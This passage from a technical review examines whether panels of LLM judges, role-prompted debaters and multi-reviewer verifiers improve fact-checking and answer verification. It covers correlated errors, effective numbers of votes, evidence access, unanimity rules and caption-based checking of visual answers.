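Ji's study doesn't compare a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge with a panel of three. The closest test is a run on WiCE, where the panel scored 83.6% when the roles could read the earlier round and 78.8% when they couldn't. This is the study's best evidence that exchanging arguments helps, but it covers one dataset and has no margin of error.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the evidence fixed. They gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 300 claims, each with a packet containing the annotated evidence and some unrelated passages. In their "Tribunal", an advocate and a challenger propose quotations for and against the claim. An auditor then judges each quotation without knowing what it is meant to show, and a program derives the verdict.

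| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five readings by the same judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| One judge, overruled when the Tribunal decides | 195 | About 21,000 |

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the single judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge got right. When it decided, 78% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 75% for the judge. Combining the two gave about the same improvement as asking the judge five times, at a similar cost. The Tribunal also supplies the quotations behind each verdict.

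A larger Qwen judge with 27 billion parameters got only 156 right because it abstained far more often. Its definite verdicts were correct slightly more often (81%), and with the annotated evidence removed, it gave an unsupported verdict on 21 claims, compared with 43 for the smaller model. Ji describes the same kind of threshold difference. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which the team had developed using the smaller model.

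The Tribunal's roles don't debate each other. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested debate by having small models mark students' answers against reference solutions. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after debating, while one copy scored 87.8% alone. Phi-4-mini also lost 0.7 points with debate. The team suggests that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong judge can persuade one that was right.

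On general question answering, debate usually beats a single answer but not a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that five copies of a small Qwen model averaged 76.9% with a simple majority vote and at most 73.8% after debating. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. Suppose every agent starts with a belief of *p* in that answer, and an agent's belief carries the weight of *n* answers. It then hears *m* answers from its peers, of which *pm* are right on average. Its new expected belief is:

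(*pn* + *pm*) / (*n* + *m*) = *p*

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. It doesn't cover a reviewer who points to the line giving the height as 34 metres, so it doesn't rule out useful debate about evidence. It does imply that debate is worth more than a vote only if it makes correct arguments more persuasive than incorrect ones.

### Do role prompts create different reviewers?

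A panel benefits from several roles only if the roles make different mistakes. Ji measured this with a correlation that is 1 when two roles err on exactly the same examples and 0 when their errors are unrelated.

| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| VitaminC | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
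| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SciFact | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| WiCE | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The skeptic is fairly independent on WiCE and SciFact, but the advocate and expert make nearly the same errors on both datasets. Because those two can outvote the skeptic, the panel has far fewer than three effective votes. Letting the skeptic overrule them would use its independence, but the panel would then reject more correct claims, and rejecting correct claims is already its main fault on both datasets.

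Other experiments suggest that role prompts often make a model stricter or more lenient without improving its judgment, and that strong models barely respond to them. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it accepted wrong answers. The same instruction changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 0.1 points. A strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned before answering, because it rejected correct answers.

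Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested whether more varied roles improve debate accuracy. They gave 23 small models personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and chose teams whose personas ranged from nearly identical to very different. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three question sets. Teams with very different personas lost less, but on average were no more accurate than debate without personas. Within a given model, more varied personas didn't make the agents' first answers disagree more often. The agents were answering questions, so the size of the loss may differ when agents check claims.

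Prompts can also make a debate sound more critical without changing the models' choices. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models discuss opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. The models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in over 90% of comparisons.

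### Rewriting the prompts

Poorly worded roles could also explain the panel's weak results, so Ji had a model study the panel's failures and rewrite the prompts. Ji did not change the aggregation rules. Ji then compared the original prompts with seven alternatives on 120 new examples, 20 from each dataset.

The best alternative, which started by rewriting the skeptic's prompt, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, a gain of 5.8 points. It corrected seven wrong verdicts and introduced no new errors. If the change had no effect, a result this one-sided would occur about 1.6% of the time. But Ji tried seven alternatives, and picking the best of seven makes a lucky result more likely. Correcting for this raises the probability to about 11%, too high to rule out chance. A replication found a gain of 5.0 points, which is encouraging because Ji had already chosen the prompt. However, repeated runs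 with the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points.

In all seven corrected cases, the original panel had abstained and the new one gave the right verdict. The new skeptic prompt tells the model to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. This again moves a threshold without adding evidence. The new prompt may also have turned other abstentions into wrong verdicts, which would be worse for a user. The scoring wouldn't show this, because it counts abstentions and wrong verdicts alike as errors.

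The panel got another 49 examples wrong under every prompt, and 40 of these were supported claims that it rejected. Half of the 120 examples were supported claims, so the panel rejected two-thirds of them even with the best prompt. Combining the prompts wouldn't help, since the best one already solved every example that any other did.

Ji concludes that the shared model, shared evidence and fixed rules limit the panel more than the wording of the prompts does. But because the errors are one-sided, it is also possible that none of the rewrites made the panel lenient enough. The original prompts scored only 53.3% here, while the main results imply about 74% for an equal mix of the six datasets. Until someone explains this gap, the 49 persistent errors are a poor guide to how the panel performs elsewhere.

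### Who speaks first

The order of the roles can also shift the threshold. In Ji's panel, putting the skeptic first favoured rejection and putting the advocate first favoured acceptance. Accuracy on SciFact ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% across the six orders. On the other datasets it varied by 1.6 to 4.0 points, small enough that much of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

The effect may be larger when agents see earlier answers from the start. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model debate two copies of a weaker one, using ten pairs of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. When the two sides would have given different answers alone and the debate settled on one of them, the strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time if it spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy fell from 68.8% when it spoke first to 66.4% when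 it spoke last. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last recovered 1.6 of the lost points.

First-speaker effects can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), an agent playing a Republican or Democrat pulled the others towards its side when it spoke first, but the effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. The effect has less time to fade in a system that needs a verdict after one or two rounds. Collecting independent verdicts and voting on them avoids the problem.

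### Different models, evidence and rules

Ji's experiments leave three changes untested: using different models, giving each role different evidence and learning how to combine the verdicts.

Using different models doesn't guarantee different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families, on mathematics and science problems. But when Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the Tribunal's 27-billion-parameter Qwen auditor with Google's Gemma 4 31B, the auditor's errors did not become more independent of the Qwen judge's. When each model judged alone, Gemma and the large Qwen model shared more errors than the large and small Qwen models did. The choice of auditor still mattered, because the Tribunal's verdicts depended much more on the auditor than on the models proposing quotations.

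Giving each role different evidence has worked in forecasting. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three agents predict the outcomes of 250 prediction-market questions. All three read the half of the documents most relevant to the question, and the system divided the rest among them. The agents then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited. Their mean squared error was 0.165, compared with 0.182 in a standard debate where all three read every document. When the agents started with the same evidence, one round of discussion removed about three-quarters of their disagreement and made their errors almost perfectly correlated.

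Part of this gain came from how the agents communicated. When agents with identical evidence exchanged cited arguments but not their probability estimates, the error on the same questions was also 0.165. Dividing the evidence gave a clear further benefit only on a second set of questions. It is also risky for checking claims, because two passages may support a claim only in combination, and a reviewer may receive just one of them. The reviewers would then have to bring the passages together by exchanging cited documents before the final vote.

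The third change, learned aggregation, could use each role's track record instead of fixed rules. Ji tried a limited version in which a small classifier decides whether a case is worth debating or should stay with the single judge. Debating only the 5% of WiCE cases it selected turned a loss of 2.0 points into a gain of 0.6, but the classifier did not change how the panel combined its votes. Learned rules can do little if the judges all make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that more sophisticated aggregation failed to overcome correlated errors even in a panel of different models.

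## Nine models voting on the same claims

The case for a panel of different models rests on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100% accuracy. When every voter is right 68% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 75.8% of the time with three voters, 87.5% with nine and 97.0% with 25.

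In 2024 Verga and colleagues applied this idea to language models with PoLL, a panel of small models from different families, which did better than a single large judge on six datasets. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple points out that Verga's team compared its panels with the average single judge. Kohli compared a panel with its best member, which is harder to beat.

### The nine-judge test

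The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two Llama 4 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads a short premise and judges whether the premise implies a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. These labels resemble a fact-checker's "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough evidence". In AlphaNLI, a model picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events.

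Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer. A third of the items came from those with the least disagreement among people, a third from the middle and a third from those with the most. As a check on a different kind of task, the panel also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses.

To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each model chose each label for each combination of correct label and level of human disagreement. Kohli then simulated the nine votes by drawing each one separately at those rates, and took the majority.

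| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the prediction. It also scored below its best member on every dataset except MNLI, where it led by 0.2 points, or two items. Picking the best judge after seeing the results slightly overstates that judge's accuracy, but this can't account for the 6.5-point gap on SNLI. In practice, someone would need labelled examples to identify the best judge.

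All nine models gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. Unanimous labels would have been more reliable if the models' errors were independent, because models this accurate would then almost never all agree on a wrong label. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model dissented.

### How many votes the panel was worth

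The *effective number of votes* expresses this overlap as a panel size. Score each judge 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. Suppose that these scores have the same variance σ² for every judge, and that any two judges' scores have correlation φ. The average score of *k* judges then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much:

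*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

If φ is 0, a panel of *k* judges counts as *k* independent votes, and if φ is 1, it counts as one. On MNLI the average correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so adding more similar judges could not raise the MNLI total above about 2.6. The nine judges counted as 2.35 votes on SNLI, 2.48 on AlphaNLI and 1.99 on RewardBench.

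Choosing models from different companies did little to lower the correlation. Pairs from the same company averaged about 0.44 on MNLI, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step gave slightly worse results, with 1.94 effective votes and a panel accuracy of 69.2%.

Part of the overlap comes from the items, because a confusing sentence misleads many readers even if they never influence each other. Kohli estimated how ten people would score on the same measure by drawing at random from the 100 labels for each item. These simulated people vote independently on any given item, yet the ten were worth only 5.8 votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. By the same formula, nine of them would be worth about 5.5 and 3.9 votes. These figures are a fairer ceiling for the nine models than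 nine votes, and the models still fell well below them.

### Weighting the votes

Kohli also tried three ways of giving the panel's better judges more weight. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without knowing any right answers. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy changed the result by at most 0.2 points. The third method gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with the others'. It raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

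Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap to the performance predicted for independent votes on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. That is also a weighting scheme, so the results support a narrower claim than Kohli's conclusion that the correlated votes are the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can get around it. Weighting by accuracy failed because judges with similar accuracy get nearly equal weights, so the majority rarely changes.

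Changing a panel's members can also raise its accuracy. Removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI, by up to 1.3 points. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with the five or seven most accurate judges from a pool of 32 models and tried every swap of one or two members. The best swaps raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. On SNLI, a panel of seven went from 85.9% to 88.6%. They also looked for the most varied panel that was still more accurate than the original. In those swaps, the judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A weaker judge that makes different mistakes can therefore help a panel more than a strong judge that duplicates another. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

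### Newer models and clearer claims

Kohli's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues tested the pool of 32 models, which included many from 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three datasets. Together, the 32 models were worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, so neither newer models nor a panel three times the size improved on the original result.

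The ambiguity of the items is a more serious limit. At least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so the "right" answer is debatable for many of the rest. On the 51 items where all nine models missed the majority label, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. A claim about a lighthouse's height leaves much less room for interpretation. But disagreement among people explains only part of the correlation, because the panel was still equivalent to just 2.67 independent votes on the 179 clearer items.

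Li and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't require a single right answer, comparing how the panel's votes split on each item with how the 100 people's votes split. The 32 models matched the human split about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would, which is slightly better than the first measure suggests but still poor for a panel of that size.

Majority voting has also done worse than the best single model on factual questions with definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

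A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. It estimated that they were worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. The average correlation was 0.36, almost the same as on SNLI, where Kohli's panel lost by 6.5 points. The formula leaves out how good each judge is, so it can't predict whether one judge will be much better than the others.

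Models can also gain from each other by building a new answer. In *Beyond Self-Checking*, nine models checked one another's work on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and the system assembled an answer from the parts that passed these checks. It scored 52.2%, 7.4 points above the best single model. A panel voting on a fixed claim can't gain this way, because it only judges the claim and doesn't construct an answer.

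### The same judges with documents

Kohli's judges saw only the sentences, while a fact-checker can consult documents. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) ran the same three small models with and without evidence to measure the difference. They used 380 claims from SciFact, half supported by a published abstract and half contradicted by one.

| | No documents | Full abstract |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance (Llama / Qwen / Gemma) | 23% / 10% / 43% | 6% / 2% / 6% |
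| Average false rejection | 40% | 21% |
| False claims accepted by all three | 10 of 190 | 0 of 190 |
| Correlation of errors on false claims | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The abstracts reduced both kinds of error. They also made the remaining false acceptances less correlated, which raised the panel's effective votes on false claims from 1.8 to 2.5 out of three. The 2.5 is a rough estimate because each judge accepted at most a dozen false claims when it had the abstract.

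Using larger models did not make up for the lack of documents. A panel of three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false claims when it had no evidence, twice as many as the small panel.

These results depend on someone having already found the right abstract. Zhou and Lin also tested a simple keyword search, which the small panel used to recheck claims it had first accepted without documents. With one retrieved sentence per claim, false acceptance fell from 21.1% to 1.6%, but acceptance of supported claims also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%. The search had found some of the relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims, so the judges must have rejected many claims, including true ones, just because the retrieved sentence didn't support them.

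Judges can share this kind of error even when they all have documents. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical packets of evidence, each model abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite label. The abstentions overlapped heavily. At least seven models abstained on each of 26 claims, while none abstained on 76 others. Some of the 26 may have had incomplete evidence or questionable labels, in which case abstaining was reasonable. A majority vote among the ten would still have left all 26 undecided.

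### Reviewers with different evidence

If the shared errors come from shared evidence, reviewers could consult different sources. Dong, Yao and Dong (2026), in *MAVERICK*, give a theorem for such a system. Each reviewer has its own sources, its own threshold and its own criteria, and the system releases an answer automatically only if all of them accept it. When they disagree, the case goes to a person. If each of *k* reviewers accepts a wrong answer with probability *p*, and their errors are conditionally independent, then the chance that all of them accept it is

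*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pᵏ*

Reviewers are *conditionally independent* if, once we know whether an answer is right, learning that one reviewer made a mistake doesn't change the probability that another will.

This works like a veto, except that disagreements go to a person instead of counting as rejections, so both automatic error rates can fall. In the earlier example of three independent reviewers and 1,000 answers, requiring all three to agree before accepting or rejecting an answer would combine the veto's 6.4% false acceptance rate with the 0.1% false rejection rate of requiring unanimity to reject. However, the reviewers would disagree on 360 of the answers, which a person would then have to check.

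Dong and colleagues tested a three-reviewer version on 5,094 bibliographic references. It gave a clear verdict on 93.4% of them and accepted none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. In smaller tests on 400 legal citations and clinical trial records, they found no errors among the automatic verdicts.

These are strong results for a practical tool, but they can't confirm the theorem's central assumption. Dong and colleagues describe the results as consistent with a false acceptance rate of at most 0.0024%, or a *p* of about 2.9% for each reviewer. At that rate, 1,280 fabricated references would produce 0.03 false acceptances on average. But seeing none is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.23%, roughly a hundred times higher. The reviewers' errors could therefore overlap a great deal without the test detecting it.

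Dong and colleagues argue that a single verifier can reduce one error rate only by raising the other, which is true of a fixed verifier that must accept or reject every case. But a single verifier could also send its least certain 6.6% of cases to a person, which would lower both of its automatic error rates.

References suit this design because several databases hold independent records of them. Elsewhere, conditional independence can be much harder to justify. *MAT-Cell* (2026), which identifies cell types, has a theorem of the same form, but its verifiers differ mainly in their prompts. Roles created by prompting one model often make nearly the same mistakes, as Ji's panel showed. For the SciFact judges working without documents, multiplying their separate false acceptance rates, as in *pᵏ*, would give about 1%, or two claims in 190, but all three accepted ten.

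Requiring unanimity also has a serious drawback when no person is available to settle disagreements. *Theoria* (2026) combined three verifiers that certify answers to hard exam questions. Working alone, each verifier certified 105 answers, of which 96 to 98 were right.

| Answers certified by | Number certified | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three verifiers | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| At least two | 109 | 102 | 7 |
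| At least one | 140 | 125 | 15 |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority removed five wrong answers and 37 right ones. The majority rule certified more right answers than any single verifier, and no more wrong ones than the best verifier.

### Close votes

The number of effective votes is an average over all items, so it can stay nearly the same when an improvement affects only a few of them. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 solutions to programming problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of those tests. The panel's effective votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

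Replacing one vote changes the count by at most one, so with seven judges it can reverse the outcome only when they split 4–3. These close votes made up 16.2% of the cases, and accuracy on them rose by 11.2 points. With nine judges the gain on close votes was 10.4 points, and on a harder set of problems it was 23.3.

This suggests that a system can save money by running an expensive extra check only on close votes, with the same result as running it every time. Letting the tests decide those votes outright, instead of replacing a judge at random, raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. But this could not correct most of the original panel's errors, since 370 of its 569 mistakes had majorities of at least 5–2.

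Much of this gain came from making the panel more lenient. Accepting every solution would have scored 80.4%, because that share of them was correct. On close votes, the panel wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct solutions, compared with 7.5% on the others. The partial tests can't reject a correct solution, because anything that passes the full set also passes part of it. The error rates below are calculated from Shu's reported figures.

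| Method | Accuracy | False rejection | False acceptance | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of seven | 82.4% | 12% | 42% | 73% |
| Panel, with tests deciding close votes | 85.6% | 6% | 47% | 73% |
| Best single judge | 87.2% | 2% | 56% | 71% |
| Partial tests alone | 87.6% | 0% | 63% | 68% |

Adding the tests halved the false rejections but let more faulty code through, and balanced accuracy didn't improve. About 79% of the solutions with close votes were correct, so accepting all of them without running any tests would have been 79% accurate. On those solutions, the panel was 62% accurate and the tests were 82% accurate.

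The table also qualifies Shu's finding that the best judge and the tests each beat the panel. They have higher plain accuracy because correct solutions are so common, but the panel catches more of the faulty ones, so a user who cares mainly about faulty code might prefer it. Shu's point about averages still holds, since a majority vote can change only where it is close. A less one-sided check would better show whether the extra evidence improves the judgement itself.

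### Limiting false rejections first

Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy both fix in advance how much each kind of error matters. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, by Nie, Ye and colleagues at Stanford, instead caps the verifier's false rejection rate, at a level such as 5%, and aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible within that limit. The paper considers scientific problems where models produce many candidate solutions, few of them are right, and experts must review whatever the verifier accepts. The cap takes priority because rejecting a right solution could mean losing a discovery.

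The benefit shows up in the experts' workload. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are right, *A* the false acceptance rate and *R* the false rejection rate. For each right solution that survives, the experts must review on average

1 + (1 − *p*)*A* / (*p*(1 − *R*))

solutions. If 5% of solutions are right and the verifier rejects 5% of those, a false acceptance rate of 62% means about 13 reviews for each right solution. Lowering it to 30% cuts the number to about seven.

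The team tested several voting rules on mathematical proofs, using 16 judgements of each solution from one open model, gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected with the cap at 5%. A score of 0% means the rule broke the cap, so the team scored it as if it had accepted every solution. Putnam100 contains competition problems, Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions that mathematicians marked step by step, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

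| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Reject if any of the 16 rejects | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Reject only if all 16 reject | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Reject above a chosen share of votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The veto rule almost always exceeded the cap on rejecting right solutions, because one mistaken rejection among the 16 judgements was enough to reject a solution. Requiring all 16 to reject stayed within the cap but let most wrong solutions through. Choosing the threshold to suit the cap worked better than either, though the best rule still depends on the model. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the veto rule rejected 82.9% of wrong solutions on Hard2Verify, matching the chosen threshold, but it exceeded the cap on the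 other two datasets.

Nie and colleagues took up to 64 judgements per solution, but the model's rejection rate for wrong solutions soon levelled off. Extra votes from the same model give a better estimate of how often it would reject a solution, but they don't make it better at telling right from wrong.

OSVerify, the team's own method, uses a proposer, which looks for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller parts of it, and a validator, which judges each suspected error 16 times. A single suspected error vetoes the solution if the validator confirms it often enough. This rule can stay within the cap because the validator filters out false alarms first. On Putnam100, with equal budgets of about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting rejected 41.4% of wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 86.2%.

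The team chose the thresholds on the same solutions it used for scoring. This favours the methods with a threshold over the fixed voting rules, though it doesn't explain OSVerify's lead over threshold voting, which had the same advantage. A real user would have to set the threshold on earlier examples, and the false rejection rate on new solutions could then exceed the cap.

The validator's distinction between serious and minor errors matters in practice. When the team ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, it found mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed them. The main results all held after correction, but a verifier that rejected any paper containing an error would have rejected all 11.

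## Checking picture answers against captions

A verifier can check an answer about an image against the image itself, as in the medical tests in the next section, or against a caption (a written description of the image).

A caption lets any text model act as the verifier, even one that can't process images. A vision-language model describes the picture once, and the system can then store the description, search it and check any number of answers against it. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists document processing, shopping recommendations and robots' memories among the applications that already use captions in place of images. The drawback is that the captioning model selects which details to include, usually before anyone has asked a question.

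### What the caption leaves out

Suppose a photograph shows a white lighthouse with a small red door. A user asks what colour the door is, and a model that can see the photograph answers "red". The verifier has only this caption: "A white lighthouse stands on a rocky headland under a cloudy sky."

| Model's answer | If the verifier rejects what the caption doesn't confirm | If the verifier accepts what the caption doesn't contradict |
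|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | False rejection | Correct acceptance |
| Green (wrong) | Correct rejection | False acceptance |

Nothing in the caption distinguishes the two answers, so both verdicts depend only on the verifier's rule for missing details. A poor verifier could even treat "white" as contradicting "red". The correct verdict is "not enough evidence", and the system should then check the photograph again.

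If captions omit the detail needed to confirm 15% of the correct answers, a verifier that rejects every unconfirmed answer has a false rejection rate of at least 15%. In the first section's example of 1,000 answers, checking and rewriting stopped helping at that rate.

CaptionQA measures how much accuracy drops when questions are answered from a caption instead of the image. It has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 photographs, documents, shopping pages and robot scenes. A vision-language model captions each image without seeing the questions, and a text-only model then answers from the caption. Accuracy dropped by 9.2 to 16.4 percentage points for strong commercial models and by 11 to 32.4 points for open models. The questions average 50 per image and are about small details, so the loss may be smaller on the questions that people usually ask.

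The text model could also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". When Yang and colleagues gave it no caption, it chose this option about 93% of the time but still answered the other 7% or so of the questions.

People also lose information when they read a caption instead of seeing the image. In *VQA* (2015), they answered questions significantly less accurately from a human-written caption than from the image. Researchers now use this loss of information to grade captions. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), for example, scores a caption by how well a text-only model can answer questions from it.

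A caption can mislead even a model that also has the image. In *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), adding a caption raised average accuracy across four models from 65.4% to 70.1% on questions about the whole scene, but lowered it from 70.8% to 63.2% on questions about details. The paper attributes the drop mainly to omissions in the captions. Its own method, which relies on the caption only for some questions, scored 69.9% on whole-scene questions and 71.2% on detail questions.

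One remedy is to tell the verifier that the description may be incomplete. *VL-GenRM* (2025) does this in a prompt for finding wrongly rejected answers. The prompt lists the objects detected in the image and tells the model to accept plausible claims that the list can't confirm. This reduces false rejections but also lets plausible errors through. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) checks the image instead, and counts a claim missing from the reference caption as an error only if the image shows that it is false.

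### A critic for questions about cartoons

Wu and Markchom (2026), in *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA*, tested a critic that works from a description. GPT-4o mini plays three roles:

1. The **visual agent** describes a cartoon frame. Its prompt asks for features such as exaggerated expressions and symbols.
2. The **language agent** answers the question.
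3. The **critic** compares the answer with the description and any subtitles, estimates its confidence, and keeps or revises the answer.

The questions come from *Pororo*, a children's series, and *The Simpsons*. A language model compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 point. The table shows the average scores. In the "language agent only" row, the agent receives the frame directly.

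| Agents used | Pororo | Simpsons |
|---|---|---|
| Language agent only | 0.8187 | 0.8403 |
| Language agent and critic | 0.8250 | 0.8403 |
| Visual and language agents | 0.8313 | 0.8819 |
| All three | 0.8375 | 0.8819 |
| BLIP-2 captions and language agent | 0.7438 | 0.8000 |
| BLIP-2 captions, language agent and critic | 0.7569 | 0.8056 |

With the tailored descriptions, the critic added 0.0062 on Pororo and nothing on The Simpsons. Wu and Markchom suggest that the critic had little to refine on The Simpsons because most answers are single words.

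The paper doesn't state how many questions it used, but every answer earns a multiple of 0.25, so the average scores limit the possibilities. The first four Pororo averages fit a test of 40 questions and the first four Simpsons averages fit 36, though some larger numbers would also fit. If Pororo had 40 questions, the critic's entire gain was a quarter of a point on one question.

Even that gain may be noise in the scoring. The paper also compares each answer with the reference using nine automatic measures of shared words or similar meaning. On Pororo, adding the critic to the language agent raised the model-scored accuracy from 0.8187 to 0.8250 but left all nine measures unchanged to four decimal places. If the critic had revised any answers, at least one of the nine would almost certainly have changed. Most likely, the answers were the same and the scoring model marked one of them differently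 the second time. If so, scoring noise alone is as large as the critic's gain in the full system. Alternatively, the nine measures may have been calculated on the answers before the critic revised them.

In the full system, all nine measures were higher on Pororo with the critic than without it, so the wording of the answers did differ. The critic may have trimmed long answers to resemble the short references. Wu and Markchom conclude that the critic plays a vital role, but they don't report how many wrong answers it corrected or how many right answers it made wrong.

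The quality of the description made a larger difference. Replacing the tailored descriptions with short captions from BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model, lowered every score by 7 to 9 points, and the critic did not make up the loss. The results were also worse than those of the language agent alone, which worked without captions. BLIP-2 differs from GPT-4o mini in both ability and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cartoon-specific prompt contributed.

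The BLIP-2 scores may also be in the wrong cells. Both scores without the critic are possible with 40 questions but not 36, while both scores with it are possible with 36 but not 40. Swapping the table's rows and columns would produce this pattern. If that happened, the critic raised Pororo from 0.7438 to 0.8000 and The Simpsons from 0.7569 to 0.8056, a gain of about two questions on each. That would be weak evidence that a critic helps more when the first answer relies on a poor caption.

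### A caption that can overrule a program

VLAgent, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning*, answers a question about a picture by running a short program, and uses a caption to check the answer. A language model writes a new program for each question. To decide whether two people in a photograph have the same gender, for example, the program locates both people, crops the image around each, runs a vision model on each crop and compares the outputs. Before the program runs, a parser checks it for mistakes, such as cropping the same person twice.

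Meanwhile, the captioning model Florence-2 describes the whole image, and GPT-3.5 checks whether the caption contains explicit clues to the answer. If the caption supports the program's answer, VLAgent treats that answer as reliable. If they disagree, VLAgent uses the answer the caption supports only when the caption's clues are explicit. In one example, the program answers "no", but the caption mentions "a grassy field" and the system changes the answer to "yes".

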